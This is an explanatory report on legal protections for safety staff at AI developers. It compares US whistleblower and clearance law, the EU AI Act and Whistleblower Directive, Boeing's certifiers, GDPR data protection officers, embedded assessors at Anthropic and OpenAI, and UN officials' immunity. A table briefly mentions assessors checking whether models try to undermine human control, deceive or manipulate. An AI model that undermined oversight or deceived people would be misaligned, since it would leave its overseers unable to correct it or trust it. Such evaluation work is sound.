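Civil servants sometimes have more freedom than contractors' employees to disclose information that is sensitive but not classified. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some overnight flights. The government fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court held that he could claim whistleblower protection because no statute barred the disclosure. The civil-service law does not limit protected disclosures to a list of recipients. Section 4701 does, and journalists are not on its list, so it would not protect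 a contractor's employee who did what MacLean did.

Secrecy could also hurt the whistleblower in court. If the government invokes the state-secrets privilege, she may be unable to use the evidence that explains why she complained. A judge can dismiss the case if it cannot proceed without that evidence.

### Losing a clearance

People who work on classified AI systems need security clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw. An employee who loses hers can no longer do that work, and her company may have no other job for her. The company can then dismiss her for lacking a clearance, a reason that on its face has nothing to do with any complaint she made.

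Thomas Egan worked at a navy submarine base in Washington State. The navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal convictions and past drinking problem, and fired him because his job required the clearance. He appealed to the board that hears civil servants' cases. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the navy had followed the required procedures but could not review its judgment that he was a security risk. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the decision to grant one belongs to the executive branch unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

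Lower courts have held that the ruling in Egan's case limits judges too. Abdelmomen El-Ganayni, a physicist, worked for the contractor that ran a government nuclear laboratory in Pennsylvania. The Energy Department revoked his clearance after he publicly criticised the FBI and American foreign policy, and he sued, saying the government had punished him for his speech. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled against him. It accepted that judges could hear constitutional claims about clearances, but found that he could not prove his without asking a court to second-guess the government's security judgment. An AI engineer who said the Pentagon had revoked her clearance for speaking out would face the same obstacle.

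Contractors' employees who face losing a security clearance generally get written reasons and a hearing at the Pentagon. The president created this procedure after *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court sided with William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance and his job because of secret informants' statements. But the judge at the hearing works for the Pentagon, must resolve doubts in favour of national security, and decides whether the employee is a security risk, not whether someone was retaliating.

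Since 2014 federal law has also prohibited revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, and Congress extended this protection to contractors' employees in 2018. The engineer can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the decision. The agency can restore her clearance and pay limited compensation, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. The law does not let her challenge the merits of the revocation in court.

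The company can also start the process, because contractors must report information that casts doubt on a cleared employee's reliability. A manager could use this duty to get rid of a safety lead, for example by reporting that she had mishandled sensitive material. Grassley's bill would forbid a retaliatory report, since it bars discrimination "in any other manner", but the company would argue that Egan's case stops courts from reviewing the report. In a 2012 discrimination case against the FBI, a federal appeals court allowed such a claim only where a colleague had knowingly given security officials false information. Under that standard, the lead would lose if the report was true, even if her manager made it out of spite.

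### One employee's route to court

Suppose Congress passes Grassley's bill this winter and it is in force when the safety lead receives her order in March 2027.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | Her manager tells her to approve the release by Friday. The bioweapons test needs nine more days. |
| Wednesday 3 March | She warns an executive who can stop the release. |
| Friday 5 March | She refuses to sign. The company fires her, and a colleague approves the model. |
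| Thursday 11 March | The test would have finished. |
| Friday 12 March | She complains to the Labor Department. |
| Tuesday 11 May | The department's 60-day period for investigating ends. |
| Thursday 3 June | Her 90 days for filing a complaint would have run out. |
| Wednesday 8 September | The department's 180 days for a final decision end. |
| Thursday 9 September | If it has not decided, she can sue. |

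She could therefore sue 188 days after losing her job, exactly 26 weeks after the test would have finished. If she had waited until 3 June to complain, she could not have sued until 1 December.

If the investigators found reasonable cause to believe the company had retaliated, the department could order it to reinstate her while the case continued, even if the company objected. But investigations often take much longer than 60 days. If the Pentagon had withdrawn her clearance, the department could not restore it, so an order to reinstate her in a classified job might be useless.

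If she filed the lawsuit, a jury would probably not hear it before late 2029, because federal civil cases commonly take more than two years to reach trial.

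## European Union law and its national-security exception

Staff at AI developers in the European Union already have protection of the kind Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, their employers have not been allowed to punish them for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. The rules on proof and company documents favour employees more than most American laws do. However, the protection covers reporting but not refusal, and a government can remove much of it by classifying the evidence.

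### How the two laws fit together

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms, such as those from biological weapons), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, these duties apply to any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model it offers in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. California's threshold is ten times as high.

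Employees' protection comes from an older law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. The list did not mention the AI Act, so legislators included Article 87 in the Act. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, states that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation".

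This link may not hold everywhere, because a directive requires each member state to pass its own law and does not by itself bind private employers. In 1989 Paola Faccini Dori signed up for an English correspondence course, then tried to cancel under a consumer directive that Italy had not yet put into national law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1994 that she could not use the directive against a private company.

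An AI company's employee has a better argument, because the AI Act is a regulation and regulations bind companies directly. She could argue that Article 87 makes the Directive's rules binding too, though a court might disagree. She would not need this argument in France, where whistleblower law covers any breach of EU law. Germany's law lists the fields it covers, so she would need the argument there if the list left out the AI Act.

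### Which breaches count

The Directive covers unlawful acts and acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules. An employee could, for example, report a company for running a token test of its AI model's bioweapons risk just so it could say it had tested.

She can also report a breach that has not happened yet if it is "very likely to occur". The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market (Future of Life Institute, *Article 2*), so a company might argue that it breaks no law until it releases the model. An employee who knows on Wednesday that an untested model will go on sale on Friday does not have to wait for the release. Her position is weaker if the company will only use the model internally. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the two laws, consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks from internal use alone.

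Article 55 still applies to a company that rewrites its own framework. However, the article does not specify a bioweapons test or how long one should take, so the employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the remaining assessment is inadequate.

The Directive does not protect reports of a danger that breaches no EU rule, but British law can. French law also goes further, protecting reports of a threat to the general interest.

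The European Convention on Human Rights can help too. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 16 documents about multinational companies' taxes. A court fined him €1,000. In 2023, just over ten years after he handed over the documents, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It accepted that the public may have an interest in learning about conduct that is legal.

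### Who can report, and to whom

The Directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and board members who learn of a breach through their work. It also protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. If OpenAI hired an evaluation firm, the firm's evaluators in Berlin would therefore have protection that Grassley's bill does not offer, and ending the firm's contract early could count as retaliation.

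EU whistleblower protection does not depend on citizenship, but Koivula and Koch explain that the whistleblower must either work in the EU or have a contract under EU law. Most staff at OpenAI's and Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters meet neither condition. They can send a report to Brussels, but American law would determine whether their employer may punish them for it, and SB 53 does not list any foreign regulator among the recipients of protected reports.

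The employee must reasonably believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. She is still protected if she is wrong, unlike an employee who relies on California's rule on refusal.

She may report inside the company, to a national authority, or both. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Governments are supposed to encourage people to try this channel first, but whistleblowers who go straight to an authority keep their protection, according to a 2019 paper from the Council of the European Union.

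Reports to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same terms as reports to national authorities. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has run a reporting tool since November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office's two other complaint routes require complainants to give a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

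For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no guaranteed protection from retaliation. Guaranteed protection began on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office also gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the AI Office's enforcement actions.

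An employee may go to the press if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may go to the press immediately if she reasonably believes the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage. She may also go immediately if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

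The exception for irreversible damage fits some AI releases well, because a company cannot take back a dangerous model's weights once it has published them. It can still switch off a model that it keeps on its own servers, so an employee has a weaker case for skipping the authorities in that situation.

### Proof and documents

In court, the employee has to prove only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Even under the American laws most favourable to employees, she usually has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The EU presumption has no time limit, while the one Ganz and Koch recommend to American legislators applies if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report.

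Under Article 21 of the Directive, an employee is not liable for disclosing information if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She can use this defence against claims over confidentiality, trade secrets, copyright, data protection and defamation, so it is much broader than the American trade-secret immunity. A confidentiality or arbitration agreement cannot take away her rights under the Directive.

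A protected whistleblower is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. Joyce Quinlan, the executive in the New Jersey case, would probably have faced little legal risk for copying her employer's files, but she would still have needed a good reason for disclosing each document. An employee who sends an entire internal archive to the AI Office will struggle to show that disclosing all of it was necessary.

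The immunity applies only in Europe, so it is no defence to an American export prosecution.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, while Meta has declined.

Signatories of the code promise to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year, let staff challenge decisions about risk, and keep risk-management staff independent. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that she reasonably believes to be true. This last promise applies even when no law has been broken, so it covers dangers that the Directive leaves out. But it is a commitment to the regulator, and the code gives a dismissed employee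 no right to sue over it.

Some of the code's other measures would help a safety lead whose manager wants a quick release. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model. If a signatory changes its framework, it must record why and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, a much shorter deadline than California's.

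The framework must also describe whether governments influence the decision to release a model, and by what process. If it describes no such process, a company that quietly lets a defence ministry set its release date is departing from what it told the regulator.

The code does not bind companies that have not signed it, but they must still comply with Article 55. Kodama and Chen explain that these companies have to show the AI Office how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. They can also expect more requests for information. Meta's European staff have the same protection under the Directive as staff at the other companies, but the code's promise about reports of systemic risk does not cover them.

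### Where the protection stops

The Directive does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or their laws on classified information, and its immunities for disclosing information are expressly subject to both limits. An employee who may lawfully give the AI Office a trade secret can therefore still go to prison if she includes classified information.

The AI Act has its own exclusion for AI systems that companies supply or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* gives the legislators' reasons, which include the special position of defence policy under the EU treaties and the role of international law.

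The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion considerably. If a company sells the same system to an army and to police forces, the Act still applies to that system. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer that offers one model to both the public and the military probably keeps its duties under Article 55.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that even this exclusion may be too wide. In 2020, in cases about laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for the security services, the Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a state pursues national security by imposing duties on private companies. By that reasoning, the AI Act might still apply to a developer even when its customer is an army. The argument is plausible, but legislators knew about the ruling when they wrote the exclusion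 to cover any "type of entity", and the court has not yet decided whether they had the power to make it that wide.

The Directive would do little to protect the engineer whose tests show Gemini mistaking civilians for fighters. A purely military targeting system falls outside the AI Act, so she may have no breach to report. If she worked in France, she could rely on the French rule about threats to the general interest, provided her evidence was not a defence secret.

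The Directive also contains no right to refuse. It defines retaliation as harm prompted by a report, so an employee who declines to approve a model without reporting anything has no claim under it. A 1989 EU law on workplace safety protects workers who leave their posts in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, but it was written for hazards like fires and gas leaks. EU law forbids companies from telling their data protection officers how to do their job, but AI safety staff have no equivalent protection. National employment law provides some help. In France, for example, an employer needs a genuine and serious reason to dismiss someone, and refusing an unlawful order is not normally such a reason.

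How well the Directive works also depends on the country. A July 2024 review by the European Commission, summarised in its *Protection for whistleblowers*, found that every member state had adopted the main provisions, but it found shortcomings, including in the rules on which breaches are covered, the exemptions from liability and the penalties for retaliation. Some authorities do not accept anonymous reports. Several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which had not yet named a specialist authority to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

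### A skipped assessment in Paris

Suppose a biosecurity researcher works in the Paris office of an American developer that has signed the code. On Tuesday 2 March 2027, the parent company in California tells her team to skip the remaining nine days of its biological-risk assessment. The model will go on sale worldwide, including in the EU, that Friday.

The order came from California, but that makes no difference because the AI Act applies to developers wherever they are based, and the Directive covers breaches at another organisation that an employee deals with through her work. On Wednesday she reports the problem through the company's internal channel and the AI Office's tool, attaching the parent's email and the unfinished results. These documents help to show that she has reasonable grounds to believe a breach is very likely.

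The French subsidiary dismisses her the following Monday. It would have to prove a good reason unrelated to her report. French law treats a retaliatory dismissal as void, so she can ask for her job back, and she can ask a labour court for an urgent order. In 2023 France's highest court ruled in favour of an employee of the defence company Thales who had lost her job after reporting suspected corruption. It held that judges hearing an urgent claim must examine whether the employer has shown that the dismissal was unrelated to the report. The researcher may find it harder to recover shares in the American parent, because American law probably governs the share agreement.

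None of this delays the release. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, which here means by Friday 12 March. That is a week after the release and one day after the assessment would have finished. The office could still demand a recall.

Now suppose the French defence ministry gave the order instead of the parent company, because the ministry wants to start using the model. The model is still going on sale to the public, so it is not exclusively for military use. The ministry could point to another clause of the AI Act, which preserves member states' powers over national security. The 2020 ruling suggests this clause would not excuse a private company from testing a commercial product, so skipping the assessment is probably still a breach.

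The evidence she can use changes most. French whistleblower law does not protect the disclosure of facts or documents covered by defence secrecy. If the ministry has classified its order and she received it in confidence, she could face up to seven years in prison for sending it to Brussels. She could leave out the ministry and report only that the company had skipped the assessment, but if the ministry had classified that fact too, she could not safely report anything. A French court can ask the minister to declassify the material, and an independent commission gives its opinion, but the minister decides.

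The company would have a weaker excuse if the order came from the Pentagon. The AI Act preserves the national-security powers of EU member states, not those of the United States, so the company would still have to finish the assessment before selling the model in Europe. But the researcher might be no safer, because French criminal law also protects classified information that allies share under security agreements.

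## Safety posts that the law protects inside companies

In a few private-sector jobs, the law forbids managers to interfere with an employee's core duties. At Boeing, some engineers approve aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. In the EU, data protection officers check how their employers handle personal information. The closest role at AI companies is the embedded assessor, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit some in autumn 2026.

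### Boeing's certifiers

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must find that the design meets federal safety standards, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets large manufacturers do much of the checking under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Members of Boeing's ODA unit compare designs and test results with the regulations and sign findings in the FAA's name, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers. At the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, the unit had about 1,500 members, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them.

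Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several of Boeing's certifiers knew about the session, and the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a November 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the certifiers who responded had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported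 it.

The FAA also alleged that certifiers in two ODA units had reported to unapproved managers between 2017 and 2019, and that outside managers had pressured or interfered with unit members. It proposed a penalty of about $1.07 million.

### The ban on interference

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new member of an ODA unit and extended the airline industry's whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' staff. Another provision of the reform, codified in the U.S. Code as *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with a certifier's work, and both the supervisor and the company can face civil penalties.

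Here, unlike under whistleblower law, a supervisor can break the law even if the certifier has reported nothing and can't prove retaliation. That difference would matter to the safety lead. But the U.S. Code defines interference narrowly. The term covers "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the certifier improperly. It also covers giving her other duties that conflict with certification. A manager who politely reminds her of the delivery date every morning might stay within the law.

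The ban's effectiveness is hard to measure because nobody has repeated the 2016 survey in a comparable form. In 2021, only months after the reform passed, the FAA questioned a small sample of Boeing's certifiers, and 35% reported problems such as pressure or difficulty being open with the agency. The same year, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's structure did not make its certifiers independent enough, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

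Better evidence came in February 2024 from an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to set up. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference. But employees still hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation, and managers could still punish certifiers through their salaries and layoff rankings.

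In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that included the loss of a door plug from a 737 MAX in flight. One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX that the certifier had found did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The safety lead's situation is almost the same.

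The certifier reached the right conclusion, and the regulator found out about the pressure. But the fine came about a year and a half after the period in question, covered hundreds of other violations too, and equals roughly 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The regulator said it had used its maximum penalty authority, and its announcement mentioned no penalty for the employee who applied the pressure. If that employee was not a supervisor, the ban that applies to individuals did not cover them.

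### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or handling of sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, checks that it complies with the law and deals with the national data regulator. She can be an employee or an outside contractor.

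Article 38(3) forbids the organisation from giving her instructions about these tasks and from dismissing or penalising her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. Under EU regulators' guidance, penalties include delaying a promotion or withholding a benefit that other employees receive, and even a threat can count. On paper, this covers the quiet punishments that the expert panel found at Boeing.

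The EU rule is weak because it only forbids dismissing a data protection officer "for performing" her tasks, so an employer can give another reason. In 2018 the German engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who also ran its legal department, and said it was restructuring and outsourcing the work. Under EU law alone, she would have had to show that her data protection work was the real reason, and the researchers OpenAI fired would face much the same difficulty. But German law allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for a serious cause, whatever the employer's motive, and restructuring was not one. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that a country may give this extra protection, as long as the protection does not keep an unqualified or incompetent officer in the post.

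In another German case, the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden removed the chair of its works council from his second role as data protection officer. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties involve deciding why or how the organisation processes personal data, because they would be checking their own decisions. In 2022 Berlin's data regulator announced a €525,000 fine over such a conflict, against a company whose officer also managed two firms that processed data for it.

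The same principle would bar an executive who helps decide when to release a model, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, from also serving as the company's independent safety officer.

But a data protection officer has far less power than a Boeing certifier. She can tell the company that a project is illegal, but the company can go ahead anyway. EU data regulators gathered more than 17,000 replies about the role in 2023 and found that some officers lacked resources, independence or access to top management.

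### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors work for other organisations, so an AI company cannot cut their salaries or pass them over for promotion. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of computing power that they provide for free. Embedded assessors hold their position inside a company by agreement rather than by statute, and the agreements vary widely.

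Six METR employees have laptops, desks and internal tools at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Newer evaluators get worse terms, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

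METR's first report under this arrangement appeared on 5 November, a week after the work for it ended. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. That compares badly with a pilot METR ran at four companies early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could state that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of the November report at least learned how much was missing, but they had to trust METR about the rest.

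OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, allow the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six staff for four months; OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
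| METR | Misbehaviour during one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges these limits and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Giving the committee those findings could be the most useful term in any of the agreements, because people with the power to act would see evidence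 that the public can't.

The rules on talking to staff are much worse. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So a safety lead who wanted to mention her unfinished test in confidence would reveal herself to her employer. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also could not publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way, though Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet.

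The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator could carry one developer's secrets to another. But they also set the terms. On 5 October both were still seeking strict editorial control, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, though Anthropic's position softened within days. By early December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to answer its main questions (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

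OpenAI admitted these assessors voluntarily, and the Apollo and Transluce pilots will expire unless it agrees to continue them. Both companies have signed a White House accord promising to use outside evaluators, but either could keep that promise and still replace an evaluator it dislikes.

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, although it admits the parallel is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The main difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away. American law gives them the right to inspect its books and makes corruptly obstructing them a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

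### What a protected AI safety post would need

The feature most worth copying from aviation is the required signature. If a statute prohibited the release of a new model until an approved safety officer had certified that the required tests were complete, the lead could keep her nine days by declining to sign. Unlike whistleblower laws, this rule would make the release itself illegal. The law would also need to prevent the company from simply finding a more cooperative signatory, for example by requiring it to tell the regulator about every refusal before asking someone else.

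She would then need the GDPR's ban on instructions and penalties, which is broader than the American ban on "blatant or egregious" interference. Under that ban, her manager could not lawfully order her to approve the model by Friday. Germany's rule on dismissal would also help, because a company could not get rid of her by reorganising her department. Her protection should extend to ordinary layoffs and pay, where Boeing's certifiers remain exposed. Otherwise, her bonus and equity could depend on the same executives who wanted the model released.

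Embedded assessors avoid that problem because someone other than the company pays them, but as outsiders they see less than an inside officer. A statute could combine an inside officer who signs with outside assessors who check her work. It could also give the assessors access that the company cannot withdraw and let staff speak to them without telling their managers.

The hard part is deciding what the officer would certify. A Boeing certifier checks an aircraft against detailed regulations that took decades to develop. AI has no comparable rules, so an officer who could block any model she considered unsafe would rely mostly on her own judgment. An AI company could reasonably object that one overcautious employee might delay a valuable model for months.

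A narrower power, to certify facts, would be easier to defend. The officer could certify, for example, whether the bioweapons test had run for its full length and whether the evaluators had the access they needed. The company could appeal to a regulator, which would have to decide within days. Even this power would work only if the company could not drop the test first, so the regulator would have to set the minimum tests or approve any change to them.

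### The regulator behind the post

Boeing's certifiers get their authority from the FAA, which can withdraw a delegation "at any time for any reason" it considers appropriate. After the crashes, the agency took over Boeing's job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It returned part of that job in September 2025, two weeks after proposing the $3.1 million fine. The FAA's power to withdraw delegations restrains the company, but it leaves a certifier with little recourse against the agency.

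Regulators can also give in to the companies they oversee. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. The National Transportation Safety Board later blamed the door-plug accident partly on ineffective FAA inspections and audits, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

Carmen Segarra's experience suggests that an examiner whom a company cannot fire can still lose her job if her own employer dismisses her. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York employed her as an examiner, assigned her to Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A judge rejected her lawsuit in 2014, partly because the supervisory guidance she relied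 on was not a law or regulation.

The regulator is itself under the government's authority. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, who answers to the president, "controls the personnel and activities" of the FAA, with some exceptions. Michael Whitaker, who limited 737 MAX production after the door-plug accident, left as head of the FAA on the day the presidency changed hands in 2025, about fifteen months into a five-year term.

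European data regulators have more protection. EU law requires them to act with complete independence and forbids them to take instructions from anyone, including ministers. But governments and parliaments still appoint them and decide their budgets. Hungary abolished the office of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, at the end of 2011, more than two years before his term was due to end. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law, but by then another authority had been doing his office's work for two years.

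If a defence ministry wanted the safety lead's test dropped, a statutory post would block the easiest route, which is asking her managers. The ministry could still ask the regulator to shorten the required test or withdraw her authority to sign. The UN Charter binds governments not to pressure United Nations staff, but neither the aviation law nor the GDPR gives post-holders that protection.

A government may not need to pressure the regulator if the law exempts military or national-security work. The US armed forces decide for themselves whether their aircraft are fit to fly, and the GDPR does not cover national-security activities. If an AI law had a similar exemption, the military could use an untested version of a model without the safety lead's signature, even if she had refused to certify the model for public release.

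## What international officials have that AI lab staff lack

United Nations staff may not take instructions from any government, and every member government has promised not to try to influence them. They also have immunity for what they do in their jobs, tribunals that can overrule their employer, and an organisation that can bring claims on their behalf. These protections have worked fairly well against courts and prosecutors, but badly when a powerful state used money, votes or sanctions instead.

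### A duty on both sides

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids the secretary-general and UN staff to "seek or receive instructions" from governments or other outside bodies. As international officials, they are responsible only to the organisation. The article also binds member states, each of which undertakes to respect the international character of their work and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities".

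Article 100 of the UN Charter requires UN staff to refuse instructions from governments. If a UN economist's home ministry asks her to soften a report, she must decline, even if a civil servant at home would have to obey. She does not have to show that the request is illegal or dangerous. The ministry also breaks the treaty by asking, but the article sets no penalty for doing so.

Under Article 100, the economist still answers to her own superiors. The secretary-general has authority over her work and can himself tell her to soften the report. If he does so because a government told him to, he breaches the Charter, but she would have to prove that this was his reason.

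Governments can also influence officials without instructing them. They fund the UN, nominate candidates for its jobs and lend it their own civil servants. Vladimir Yakimetz came to the UN from the Soviet government, which usually sent its nationals on fixed terms so that their careers still depended on Moscow. In 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet service. The UN let his contract run out, although his supervisors had praised his work. He lost his case before the UN's staff tribunal, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found no error that would overturn the tribunal's ruling.

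The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in 1961 that there were neutral countries but no neutral men, and he wanted to replace the UN secretary-general with three people representing the rival blocs. Dag Hammarskjöld, then secretary-general, answered in a lecture at Oxford that officials could have opinions of their own as long as they did not let those opinions, or any government's interests, decide how they did their work. Hammarskjöld had the better argument about individuals, but Khrushchev had noticed that the UN depends on governments with interests of their own.

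### Immunity for official acts

Article 105 of the UN Charter gives officials the immunities they need to do their jobs independently. The United Nations' convention on privileges and immunities (1946) sets these out. Its section 18 gives staff functional immunity, which is freedom from legal process only for acts done in an official capacity. For example, a company cannot sue an official for libel over a UN report she wrote, but her landlord can still sue her for unpaid rent.

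The same section exempts staff and their dependants from immigration restrictions. The secretary-general and the most senior officials get full diplomatic immunity, which covers their private lives too.

In 1950 a court in New York convicted Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer on the UN's staff, of espionage, which is not an official act. An official accused of a crime at work may therefore first have to argue that what she did was part of her job.

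Many people who work for the UN, such as human-rights investigators, are not on its staff. The UN's convention on privileges and immunities calls them experts on mission. Nobody may arrest or detain them on a mission or seize their papers, and their immunity for what they said and did on the mission continues after it ends.

The immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, so the organisation can waive it. The secretary-general has both the right and the duty to waive an official's or expert's immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. (Only the Security Council can waive the secretary-general's own immunity.) In 2005 Kofi Annan waived the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer, who then pleaded guilty in New York to taking bribes. An honest official cannot veto a waiver either, and so depends on the secretary-general's judgment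 and courage.

### Immunity against one's own government

An official's own country often has the most power over her, since her family, property and future career may all be there. Two cases tested whether immunity applies there too.

Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, became the UN's expert on the independence of judges and lawyers in 1994. The following year he told the magazine *International Commercial Litigation* that he was looking into complaints about businesses' influence over Malaysian courts. Two companies sued him in Malaysia for defamation and asked for 30 million ringgit each, then about $12 million. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, found that Cumaraswamy had spoken as part of his mission. The Malaysian government did not pass this finding on to its courts, which refused to stop the case.

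The UN took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In *Immunity from Legal Process* (1999), the Court held by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune. According to the Court's summary, he was immune from legal process "of every kind" for what he said in the interview, and Malaysia should have told its courts about Annan's finding. National courts must presume such a finding is right and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. The Court also held that Cumaraswamy should not have to pay any costs the Malaysian courts had imposed on him.

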